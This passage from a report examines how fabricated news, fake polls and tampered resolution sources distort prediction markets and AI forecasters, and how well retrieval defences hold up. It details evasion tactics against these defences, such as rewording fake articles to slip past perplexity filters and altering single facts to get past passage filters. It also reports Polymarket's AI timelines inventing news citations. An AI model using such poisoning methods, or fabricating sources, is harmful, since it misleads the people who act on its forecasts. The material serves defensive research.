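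AI forecasters read these prices too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn that a model may appear to match human forecasters because it copied their probabilities from its training data or search results. Such a model also copies any distortion in the price, and its agreement with the market is not independent evidence for either forecast.

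A forecaster who uses both polls and market prices can count a false report twice. Suppose she gives candidate A a 60 per cent chance and a fake poll appears with an apparent likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, or a probability of 69 per cent. If traders also believe the poll, the market price rises from 60 to 69 cents. If she treats that rise as separate evidence and multiplies her odds by 1.5 again, she reaches 77 per cent. The same poll caused the price rise, even though the price looks independent because traders are risking their own money.

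How often this happens depends on how closely markets follow polls. Eddie Vale, who worked on David Crowley's campaign for governor of Wisconsin, says in the NPR report carried by Michigan Public that markets react "belatedly to public information, like polls and news stories". Markets and polls both missed Crowley's win, but one upset doesn't show that prices never contain new information. The price rose only two cents after the fake Los Angeles poll, which suggests that traders discount some reports. Before treating a price as independent evidence, a forecaster should check whether it moved before or after the report.

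### False news from the platforms

Prediction markets also publish news, and some of it is false. Polymarket shows AI-written timelines beside many of its markets, listing events that supposedly explain past price changes. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined more than 65,000 timeline entries from 152 markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. Its findings appear in Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026).

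According to one timeline entry, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a 2028 presidential run. She had not, and the entry linked to an Associated Press (AP) story that did not exist. The Tow Center sent the AP 353 such links, and a spokesperson confirmed that none was a genuine AP story. Almost a third of the markets with timeline entries had at least one of these links.

Most of these errors look like the invented references that language models often produce, rather than deliberate deception, but some false entries came from a propaganda source. On 23 May, a timeline credited the Financial Times with reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal. The newspaper had reported only that they were "edging closer" to one. The link led to a site in the Pravda network, which had changed the report to say the deal was complete. Polymarket's timelines cited that network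 more than a thousand times, and dozens of those links were labelled with the name of another outlet, such as Reuters.

An AI forecaster that reads such a page may find the false event especially convincing because the price changes on the timeline are real. A real fall in a candidate's price can look like confirmation of the invented scandal listed beside it.

An earlier Tow Center investigation, from March, found at least eleven accounts on X that presented themselves as news sources and had some connection to Polymarket. Together they drew more than three times as many views as Polymarket's own account. A post from one of them, viewed more than five million times, claimed that over 70 per cent of licensed US estate agents had sold no homes the previous year. The report it cited put the figure at 5 per cent of active agents. The financial terms of these partnerships are unclear, and the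 Columbia Journalism Review article says that the false claims were not necessarily connected to any bet.

The companies' own accounts have also made mistakes. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* reports that Polymarket attributed a false quotation to Jeff Bezos, who publicly denied it. Kalshi wrongly suggested that the United States was in talks with Denmark about buying Greenland, then deleted the post. A Kalshi spokesperson said the company rarely gets posts wrong and distinguished such errors from inventing news for attention.

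### Tampering with the resolution source

A trader who can change the official result can profit without persuading anyone. On 15 April 2026, an anonymous Polymarket user bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would rise above the equivalent of 64°F. The market relied on a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which recorded a sudden spike that day. The user made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

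No other weather station in the area recorded the spike, local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, and the user deleted the account. The French weather service said that airport police had received a complaint about possible tampering. This is strong circumstantial evidence that someone heated the sensor, but it doesn't show who did it. Suggestions that the person used a hairdryer or a lighter come from online speculation.

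The payout implies that the contract had cost about half a cent on the dollar. A forecaster who matched that price with a probability of 0.005 would have had a squared error of 0.99, nearly the worst possible. Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so the market still depended on a single device. In July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, according to Mamudi's *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (2026).

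The war map case, from November 2025, involved a Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Under the market's rules, the town counted as captured if, by the end of 15 November, any part of one intersection appeared in red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Losing control afterwards would not change the result, so even a brief edit could decide the market. The map showed a Russian advance through the intersection, the market paid out, and the advance then disappeared.

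The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit to the institute's map on the night of 15 to 16 November, US Eastern time. The statement does not mention betting. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the map change earlier, before 10.48 UTC on 15 November, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

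Traders had put $1.3 million into the market. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and that an unnamed source indicated he had been fired. The institute did not confirm this, and there is no public proof that whoever edited the map had placed a bet or helped someone who had. The institute now displays a notice on the map while staff are changing it, and it objects to any use of its maps for betting.

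Gamblers can also pressure the people who report an event. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules did not count intercepted missiles as strikes. Fabian describes in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026) how strangers asked him to change the report to say that Israel had intercepted the missile.

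The requests became death threats, and one sender claimed the report would cost his group $900,000. A bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings if the journalist persuaded Fabian to change it. Someone also circulated a fake screenshot of an email in which Fabian appeared to promise a correction. An AI evaluator that found the screenshot might have treated it as the best available evidence, because it seemed to come from the journalist who wrote the report.

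Fabian considered changing the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but stood by it and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

In these cases traders can lose money even if they forecast the event correctly. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a contract that depends on the price of an asset, which a manipulator can influence by trading the asset. In the model, ordinary contract buyers lose money and the market maker doesn't. The buyers may not know that anyone can influence the result this way.

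### Letting AI models settle markets

One proposal is to have a language model decide the outcome. The contract would name the model and its instructions before trading began, and the model would read the evidence and return a verdict. This would be inexpensive and consistent, and gamblers could not threaten or bribe the model as they could a human judge. Polymarket does not use its AI-written timelines this way, and it displays a notice beside them saying that the text "plays no role in how this market resolves".

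The false entry about Iran shows why that restriction matters. A model that settled a market using the same search results might have paid out on a deal that did not exist. In Amirshahi's experiments, AI fact-checkers showed a similar weakness, often reversing their verdict when the evidence supported the opposite side. Naming the model in advance would make the rules clearer, but it would also let a fabricator test false articles on it before publishing one.

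Settling a market should be easier than forecasting, because the event is over and reliable reports have had time to appear. A model could find official results and thousands of genuine articles about a national election, but for a village near the front line in Ukraine it might find only a few uncertain reports and many copies of a false one. Waiting several days before settling would allow time for denials, but that would help only if someone could know the truth.

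The possibility of a false verdict would also change what the price means before the market closes. Suppose an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening and, if it doesn't happen, there is a 10 per cent chance that fabricated articles would lead the model to return a "yes" verdict anyway. The probability of a "yes" verdict is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or about 12 per cent. Traders who understood this could reasonably pay 12 cents for the contract, but an AI forecaster that took the price as the probability of the event would overestimate that probability sixfold.

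## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

The operator of an AI forecaster can try to remove false articles before the model reads them, using allow-lists, perplexity filters or passage filtering. The operator can also try to limit how far any one article moves the final forecast, by making a separate forecast from each document or partitioning retrieval. Researchers have tested these five defences on forecasts (Lu and Zhang; Zhang and Stadie). Each defence largely stopped a simple attack but failed after an easy change to the attack.

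### Allow-lists and perplexity filters

A publisher allow-list admits articles only from approved outlets. Lu and Zhang approved the 2,000 most frequent of the roughly 10,600 publishers in their archive. With this list in place, five false articles from obscure websites had no effect. About 14 per cent of low forecasts rose above 0.5, roughly as many as would by chance. The list hardly changed accuracy when there were no false articles.

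The allow-list relies on the publisher's name in the archive's records, and a fabricator can put any name there. When Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles with the names of approved outlets, 77 per cent of low forecasts rose above 0.5, compared with 74 per cent without any defence. An allow-list therefore depends on a reliable check of who published each article. Even with a perfect check, the list would probably admit paid press-release wires. It would also have admitted Wedgewood's invented polls, because The New York Times listed them.

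A perplexity filter removes text that is too predictable to a language model. Perplexity measures the model's average uncertainty about each next piece of text, and a value of 3 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. Lu and Zhang's false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, against 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that discarded 5 per cent of genuine articles removed every false one, or 92 per cent of them when a different model was used to calculate perplexity.

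This difference came from how the articles were written, not whether they were true. When Lu and Zhang generated false articles with less predictable wording, the filter caught only 31 per cent of them, and the articles it missed pushed 67 per cent of low forecasts above 0.5. Zhang and Stadie scored their own articles with a detector of machine-written text but did not use it as a filter. The detector placed 226 of 230 articles about prediction-market questions within the normal range for genuine news, so filtering by its scores would have caught almost none of them.

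### Asking a model to remove fabricated passages

In passage filtering, a model reads each retrieved passage separately and removes those it judges fabricated. Zhang and Stadie had the forecasting model screen its five passages this way, then forecast from those that remained. In 5 per cent of cases, it removed all five and forecast from the question alone. All their defence experiments used questions about share prices.

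When the researchers gave the model the false article directly, filtering cut reversals from 74 to 23 per cent. About 20 per cent of opposing stock forecasts reverse even when the search misses the article, so filtering left little of the article's effect. On the ForecastBench stock questions, reversals fell from 67 to 17 per cent. Filtering also removed the 25-point loss of accuracy seen when the article pointed the wrong way.

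The filter discarded 99.7 per cent of the invented articles, but also 34 per cent of the genuine passages. It discarded 47 per cent of the genuine articles that the forecaster had not already retrieved. Those articles are often the most useful to a forecaster, because they may contain news that the rest of its evidence lacks.

A genuine article with one altered fact usually gets past the filter. The filter removed 35 per cent of the 46 that Zhang and Stadie made, almost exactly the rate for unaltered genuine passages, so it had no detectable ability to pick them out. The altered articles reversed 32 per cent of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. They were much less persuasive than wholly invented articles, so filtering still reduced what a fabricator could achieve.

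### Why a stricter filter can make things worse

A filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the false articles than of the genuine ones. Filtering multiplies the ratio of false to genuine articles by the share of false articles kept, divided by the share of genuine articles kept. For invented articles, Zhang and Stadie's filter multiplied the ratio by 0.003/0.66, or about 0.005. For articles with one altered fact, the multiplier was 0.65/0.66, so the ratio barely changed.

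Filtering for relevance can raise the share of false articles. Lu and Zhang's stricter forecaster kept only articles rated at least 5 out of 6 for relevance, while the basic one also accepted those rated 4. Most false articles passed either threshold, so the higher one mainly removed genuine news, leaving false articles as the majority of those the stricter forecaster used.

Grading passages for correctness didn't help either. One of Zhang and Stadie's simple forecasters graded each passage as correct, ambiguous or incorrect and dropped the incorrect ones. When it received the false article, it reversed 84 per cent of the forecasts that had opposed the article, about the same share as forecasters without this step.

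*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters. One groups passages by meaning and keeps the largest group, and another removes passages whose opening words closely match the question. The last asks a model to answer from memory and removes passages that clearly contradict its answer. On three sets of general-knowledge questions, the system cut the share of answers that repeated the planted claim from 67 to 3 per cent, from 87 to 14 per cent and from 64 to 4 per cent.

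These filters fit news forecasting poorly, and Munir and colleagues did not test them on forecasts. A model has no memory of yesterday's events, and a false news story does not have to repeat the question. Keeping the largest group could also discard a true scoop. The memory check added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

### Why a median resists a few false articles

An operator can stop a false article from reaching most of the runs behind a forecast without having to recognise it as false. Suppose each of eight runs gives candidate A a 0.20 probability of withdrawing, or 0.95 if it reads the false article.

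| Runs that read the false report | Median forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The median of eight forecasts is halfway between the fourth and fifth when they are sorted. One extreme forecast doesn't change the median here, but it raises the mean. If four runs are corrupted, the median falls between an uncorrupted forecast and a corrupted one, and if five are, both middle forecasts are corrupted.

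Forecasts from real runs differ, so the median usually moves a little. If the honest forecasts are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, their median is 0.20. If the false report raises the 0.10 forecast to 0.95, the median rises to about 0.24. If it raises the three lowest forecasts to 0.95, the median rises to about 0.33. As long as fewer than half the runs are affected, the median stays within the range of the original forecasts.

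This protection requires keeping the runs' evidence separate. If all eight search the same archive, they can all find the same article, in which case taking the median doesn't help.

### Separating the evidence

Lu and Zhang's defence was to make a forecast from each document separately, plus one with no documents, and report the median. This reduced the share of low forecasts that rose above 0.5 from 56 to 18 per cent with one false article, and from 74 to 52 per cent with five. The system typically made about seven forecasts per question, so five false articles could control the median.

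This defence also improved accuracy when there were no false articles, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Reading one article at a time stopped the small models from raising their probabilities as coverage grew. A larger model may not have this bias, but if it read articles separately, it still couldn't combine facts from different ones, such as a poll in one and a filing deadline in another.

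Partitioned retrieval lets each run read several articles. Zhang and Stadie randomly divided their archive into eight parts, gave each of eight runs its own part to search, and reported the median. A single false article is in only one part, so it can reach at most one run.

The false article reversed 82 per cent of opposing forecasts when all eight runs received it, but only 14 per cent when it was in one run's part of the archive. This comparison exaggerates the practical benefit of partitioning, because an ordinary search often misses the article. When the systems searched for themselves, the reversal rate was 20 per cent with a shared archive and 15 per cent with a partitioned one, a difference that could be due to chance.

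Several fake articles can defeat the partition if they land in different parts. Four articles that described the same invented event from different angles reached 36 per cent of runs, and reversals rose from 15 to 38 per cent. Four articles can reach at most half the runs, but that may be enough to reverse a stock forecast. If four runs predict a rise of 0.5 per cent and four predict a fall of 2 per cent, the median is a fall of 0.75 per cent.

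### What certified robustness guarantees

Zhang and Stadie based their partition on RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents it retrieves. RobustRAG divides the documents into groups, gets a separate answer from each group and combines the answers to limit any one group's influence.

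For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer will meet a minimum quality, whatever a fabricator writes in a fixed number of passages. The proof holds even if the fabricator knows exactly how the defence works. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question where each passage gives one vote. Suppose a fabricator can replace one of ten passages, and the other nine votes split six to three. One false vote can't change the winner, so the answer is certified. If the nine split five to four, a false vote could produce a tie, so the answer can't be certified.

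With one passage in ten corrupted, RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, guaranteed correct answers to 69 to 71 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent of the questions with short written answers. The guarantee disappeared when half the passages were corrupted. RobustRAG did better against the specific attacks tested, which succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

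Calculating the guarantee requires clean passages and the correct answer, so a user can work out how often a system is safe on a set of test questions, but not whether today's forecast is safe.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gets a separate answer from each document and has another model check every pair of answers for a contradiction. It then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it keeps the one whose documents ranked higher in the search.

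Shen and colleagues prove that this set will very probably contain no false documents if there are enough documents, at most a fifth of them are false and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half are false. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, a single document containing hidden instructions at the top of the results cut accuracy from 77 to 49 per cent without the defence and from 76 to 70 per cent with it. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false claims.

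Both guarantees depend on having enough genuine documents that answer the question, and forecasters often lack them. If candidate A has no plans to withdraw, most genuine articles about the campaign won't mention withdrawal. RobustRAG and the tested version of ReliabilityRAG both exclude "I don't know" answers, which could leave the false report as the only document with an answer. Separate probability forecasts avoid this problem because a run that finds no relevant news can still give the base rate.

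A false report may also contradict none of the genuine ones. The invented $2.5 billion fine against Disney, for example, was compatible with genuine stories about the company's films. ReliabilityRAG also assumes that a fabricator will struggle to reach the top of the search results, but in Lu and Zhang's archive the highest-ranked false article had an average rank of 3.4.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms many small combinations of the retrieved texts and chooses one whose meaning is close to that of most others. Its guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations are free of false texts. Ten texts taken two at a time make 45 combinations. Two false texts leave 28 clean combinations, but three leave 21, so the guarantee fails. In one test with a fifth of the texts corrupted, the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time and accuracy was 71 per cent. Like RobustRAG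 and ReliabilityRAG, PRA-RAG was tested on question answering, not forecasting.

### Filtering and partitioning together

Zhang and Stadie also combined their two defences, so that each of the eight runs searched its own part of the archive and filtered what it found. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed when the systems searched for themselves. When the team re-ran the undefended system without any false article, 9 per cent reversed.

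| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering | Runs with a false article left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15.4% | 10.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38.5% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 genuine with one fact altered | 11.5% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 4 altered | 16.7% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| 8 altered | 18.5% | 14.3% | 23.5% |
| 16 altered | 25.9% | 17.9% | 38.2% |

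Together, the filter and the median withstood four false articles, whether invented or altered. The filter caught nearly all the invented ones, and the altered ones that passed it reached too few runs to control the median. A fabricator had to publish many altered copies to have more effect. With 16 copies, a false article remained in most of the runs for 38 per cent of questions.

Zhang and Stadie decided beforehand to count the combination as beaten if reversals rose by at least ten points from the four-article level and chance could not explain the rise. Reversals rose by 11 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 20, though the test used only 42 questions. The defence was weaker with 16 articles but still limited the damage, as the reversal rate was not clearly different from the 9 per cent that occurs by chance.

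### The cost on days without an attack

Most forecasts will probably involve no fabricated evidence, so a defence's effect on ordinary forecasts matters as much as the protection it gives. Zhang and Stadie measured how often each defence changed the decision a user would take when nobody had planted false evidence. They compared these changes with those from rerunning the undefended system, because forecasts vary from run to run.

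| Defence | Decisions changed | Changed by a re-run | Genuine passages discarded | Model calls per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage filtering | 27% | 18% | 34% | 6 |
| Partitioned retrieval | 21% | 9% | none | 8 |
| Both | 29% | 9% | 39% | 48 |

After allowing for random variation, filtering changed about 9 per cent of decisions, partitioning 12 per cent and both together 20 per cent. Many of the changes were towards caution. With both defences, the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 per cent. With filtering alone, only 37 per cent of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on remained so and kept the same direction.

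Partitioning discards nothing, but it reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. A true scoop from one outlet appears in only one part of the archive, so taking the median suppresses its effect, as it would for a fake. The problem should shrink once other outlets report the news, but by then a trader may have lost the advantage of reading it early.

Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy, but a forecaster of short-term share prices can lose useful news without scoring noticeably worse. Elections would be a better test, because polls and other news carry more information about the result.

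The cost of the 48 model calls (40 to screen passages and eight to forecast) is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. A simple forecast in Zhang and Stadie's experiments cost about 0.3 cents, so 48 calls at that price would cost about 14 cents. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster cost 26 cents per forecast.

Partitioning also requires control of the archive, which is a bigger obstacle. Systems that search the open web, including the commercial versions of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system, can't divide a search company's index into eight parts. Of the defences Zhang and Stadie tested, these systems can use only the filter, and altered articles usually get past it. An operator could instead assign each agent different websites, but Zhang and Stadie did not test this.

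### Checking whether sources are independent

Lu and Zhang recommend checking claims against several sources with independent origins. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for judging whether an AI system has done this. The method checks whether the main claim has a citation, whether at least two sources support it and whether those sources have separate origins. If the sources conflict, it also checks whether the system reports the disagreement and weighs them sensibly.

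Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed a correctness test. In 33.2 per cent of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that all traced back to one source. The team then trained a small model to grade answers against the checks, and it gave exactly the right grade in 83.9 per cent of test cases. Using its grades to train another model raised that model's average grade from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7.

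The grades measure how well an answer uses its sources, not whether the sources are true. If someone fabricates two reports that appear unrelated, an answer that relies on them could earn a high grade. Zhao and colleagues worked with answers to factual questions, so the effect on forecasts is unknown.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method that reads only the reports can always give the correct forecast. The same set of reports could come from one origin or from several independent ones, and the correct forecast would differ between the two cases.

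Bara also had language-model agents report on invented documents, then combined their reports as though they were independent. The range of estimates contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32 reports on the same source, because the repetition made the range far too narrow.

Bara tested a program that grouped similar reports and counted each group as one source, but the count depended much more on the reports' wording than on how many origins they had. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the real number of origins changed it by only 0.04. Zhang and Stadie suggest grouping near-duplicates as a defence against repeated copies, but Bara's result implies that copies with varied wording would often escape it. Bara's experiment used artificial documents, and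 nobody has measured how much genuine news a forecaster would lose by using such a rule.

### Tracing a forecast to the passage behind it

Other tools look for the document that caused a bad answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey of attacks and defences, notes that these tools are designed for use after someone has noticed a misleading output. RAGOrigin, the tool in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), narrows the search to texts that the AI system probably retrieved, then looks for those that closely match the question and make the wrong answer much more likely. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to find the exact words responsible.

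The starting point is harder to identify in forecasting. An answer that names the wrong mountain is clearly wrong, but a probability of 0.8 for an event that doesn't happen may have been reasonable. The outcome would also come too late to help anyone who had already acted on the forecast.

An operator could trace every forecast in advance by rerunning it several times, leaving out a different passage each time. If a forecast of 0.55 falls to 0.30 without a particular article, that article is the first one to check. With five passages, this takes only five more model calls. But it can miss a story that appears in several articles, because the remaining copies may keep the forecast unchanged. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, one false article reversed as many confident forecasts as three did, so removing one of three might change nothing. The operator would have to remove all the articles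 about an event together. Zhang and Stadie propose tracing forecasts to the passages behind them but have not tested it as a defence.

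## Can the origin of evidence be verified?

An operator who traces a forecast to one article still has to check who issued the article, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether its content is true. Cryptographic tools can identify the issuer and reveal later changes, but they can't establish whether the content is true. Three false reports from 2026 show the difference between these checks.

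| Report | Did the named source issue it? | Did anyone alter it afterwards? | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgewood's polls | Yes | No | No |
| The "AP story" about a presidential run by Ocasio-Cortez | No | There was no original | No |
| The Financial Times report on Iran, as copied by a Pravda site | Yes, in its original form | Yes | No |

If news outlets digitally signed their stories, software that checked the signatures would have rejected both the AP story and the altered Financial Times report. It would not have caught Wedgewood's polls, because Wedgewood issued them.

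### What pollsters have to disclose

For polls, the main safeguard is disclosure. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members to publish, with their results, who sponsored and conducted the research, the exact questions and dates, how they recruited and weighted the sample, and any screening for bots. Members must give details of how a firm manages its panel within 30 days of a request. The current version, from June 2026, reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human beings.

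AAPOR's Transparency Initiative publicly recognises organisations that promise to meet these standards. Joining is free and requires two sample reports, which two committee members review in about a month. AAPOR then reviews recent reports every two years. The reviewers check that a report describes its methods but don't judge the methods, and the published procedure includes no step to confirm that the interviews took place. Membership can still affect forecasts, because Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's site, gives more weight to polls from firms in professional organisations that promote transparency.

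The most useful requirement for catching a fabricator is access to the data file, which is how FiftyPlusOne caught Wedgewood. AAPOR expects its members to share anonymised data on request, but lets them withhold it for up to a year after publication. A forecaster who asks for the file three weeks before an election may therefore not get it until long after the result.

### How aggregators question an unknown firm

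Aggregators set their own conditions for accepting polls. Decision Desk HQ's *Polling Methodology* requires a firm to identify its leaders publicly, survey real people, and state its methods, dates and sample size. The company takes polls only from the websites of pollsters, sponsors, news outlets or campaigns, and emails the firm if anything is unclear. These rules would stop a figure falsely credited to a real pollster, but a fabricator with a website can meet the disclosure requirements by inventing a few details.

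FiftyPlusOne asks a new firm how it produced its results and leaves out any firm that doesn't answer. It requires evidence that the firm is real, but not that its polls are accurate, because its models can correct for a firm's usual errors. Public records provide a stronger check than a firm's own answers. In August 2026 they showed that James Fishback's campaign for governor of Florida had paid the head of another firm, Patriot Polling, $1,500 in January. Twelve days after the payment, Patriot released a poll of the race with a memo favourable to Fishback, without naming a sponsor.

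FiftyPlusOne suspended Patriot because it did not reply to questions about the payment. The suspension also covers any future firm that Patriot's two leaders found or manage. This rule is sensible because a new company name costs almost nothing, but it works only when the aggregator knows who founded or manages a firm.

A firm can still get listed by giving plausible false answers, as Wedgewood did. "I have to trust that people are answering my questions in good faith," Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne told Peoples and colleagues. The European Survey Research Association (ESRA) encourages journalists to examine the original sources of survey results but does not consider this enough to protect against misleading polls.

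A place on a trusted list can also be worth money. Kalshi has offered a contract on who leads the next poll of a particular race to appear under "Select pollsters" in The New York Times' tracker. A fabricator who got onto that list could bet on the contract and then publish the poll that settled it.

Readers can mistake results from simulated people for polls, even when firms disclose the simulation. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) describes a survey, covered by Axios, in which 88 per cent of Americans supposedly considered maternal mortality a serious problem. A note at the bottom of the release explained that the respondents were computer programs run by a company called Aaru. An AI forecaster that retrieved only the headline figure would miss that note. FiftyPlusOne excludes such results, partly because simulations often draw on the same earlier polls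 and public text. Their errors are therefore likely to be similar, so averaging the results does little to cancel them.

### Where the respondents come from

Even an honest polling firm has to know whether its respondents are real. Most online panels are opt-in, meaning anyone can sign up. For a probability sample, the pollster instead invites people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all US home addresses.

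Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) compares what a cheat could earn from opt-in panels and from Pew's own panel, whose members are recruited by post. Someone with five false accounts in opt-in panels, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel take fewer than two surveys a month for about $11 each, so a cheat there would earn at most about $22 a month.

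That comparison concerns people who want money, but random selection also makes it harder for someone to change a poll's result. Suppose a pollster writes to 20,000 homes and 1,000 people respond. To supply eleven of those responses, a fabricator who answered every letter he received would need to control about one home in 1,800, or more than 70,000 of the roughly 130 million households in the United States. In an opt-in panel, he would need only enough accounts to submit the eleven responses.

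Random selection doesn't stop a genuine respondent from using a chatbot. Face-to-face interviews nearly eliminate that risk too, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*, which discusses two long-running US academic surveys that use them. Both methods are expensive. The director of South Carolina's Winthrop Poll told The New York Times, in the article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that his poll had stopped doing live telephone interviews because it couldn't afford them.

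ABC News nevertheless requires a probability sample in nearly all cases and rejects polls that rely entirely on opt-in respondents. A forecaster who applied the same rule would have very few polls left in many state races. The rule also works only if the firm is telling the truth about its sample, and a fabricator can claim to have written to 20,000 homes as easily as to have used an online panel.

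### Proving that a respondent is a person

Opt-in panels can reduce the risk by checking identity when people join. Zhang and colleagues report that the platforms with low failure rates on their AI tests, such as Prolific, have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

Strict checks can exclude the people a survey is meant to reach. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) surveyed people who use devices to help them communicate. Many of the 692 responses it received through public links were suspect. After checks that included removing anyone who claimed to belong to an organisation that didn't exist, 82 respondents remained. The researchers asked them for evidence, such as a photograph of their device, and kept 53. They acknowledge that some of the other 29 may have been genuine users who couldn't or didn't want to provide proof.

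In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way to prove that someone is a person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each person once, with at least one step offline, and gives them a single digital credential. The person's phone can then prove to a survey site that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The site sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, so it can refuse a second account. Other sites see different pseudonyms, and nobody can link the pseudonyms to each other, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

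With this system, someone who invented eleven respondents would need eleven credentials. But the limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person with credentials from three issuers might open three accounts on a site that accepted them all. A person could also lend a credential to someone else, or use it and paste in a chatbot's answers.

Existing systems use different methods to check that a user is human. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes BrightID, which relies on a person's social connections, and Idena, which sets a test meant to be hard for machines. The best-known system, World, has a device called the Orb that photographs each person's face and irises to confirm that they are human and have not already enrolled. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), World keeps a signed copy of the image on the user's phone.

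Regulators have objected to the scans. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A Kenyan court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there, because the company had induced people to consent by giving them cryptocurrency. The Philippines ordered it to stop for a similar reason. Three of the people who wrote the personhood paper worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World. The paper doesn't endorse any particular system.

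Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that undocumented workers and political minorities are among those most likely to refuse biometric checks. A poll that required such checks could include only real people and still be wrong. If a tenth of the electorate refused the scan and favoured candidate A by 70 to 30, while everyone else split evenly, A's true support would be 52 per cent but the poll would show 50.

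### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature lets a reader check a file without trusting the website that supplied it. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every character in the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Changing one figure in a poll's table produces a completely different hash. The reader's software recalculates the hash from the file and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed exactly this file.

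The reader also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate from a trusted organisation links the key to a name, but it usually doesn't show whether the key's holder is honest.

To add a trusted timestamp, the publisher sends the file's hash to an independent service, which signs it together with the current time. This proves that the file existed by then and prevents anyone from backdating it. Publishers' own dates can be wrong, and some in Lu and Zhang's news archive were as late as 2029. A timestamped research plan would also have made Wedgewood's claim to have run an experiment more believable. But a timestamp doesn't show what else someone has stamped. A trader could timestamp two predictions, that A will win and that A will lose, then publish only the correct one.

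### Content Credentials

Content Credentials attach signed information to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the technical standard, and the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded in 2019, promotes it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* notes that the system works for video, audio and text as well as the news photographs people mostly associate it with.

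The signed part, called a manifest, can record who made the file, what tool they used and how the file was later edited. It also contains a hash of the content. Software verifies the signature, recalculates the hash and checks the signer's certificate against a list of trusted issuers. These checks show that the signer made these statements about this file, but they don't show that what the file depicts is genuine, since a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a forged document.

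These credentials are easily lost. If a website resizes or compresses a signed image, the hash no longer matches. According to Makeinfluence, a marketing company, most large social platforms remove the credentials when they process an upload, although some first use them to add their own label. A missing credential is therefore very weak evidence that an image is fake.

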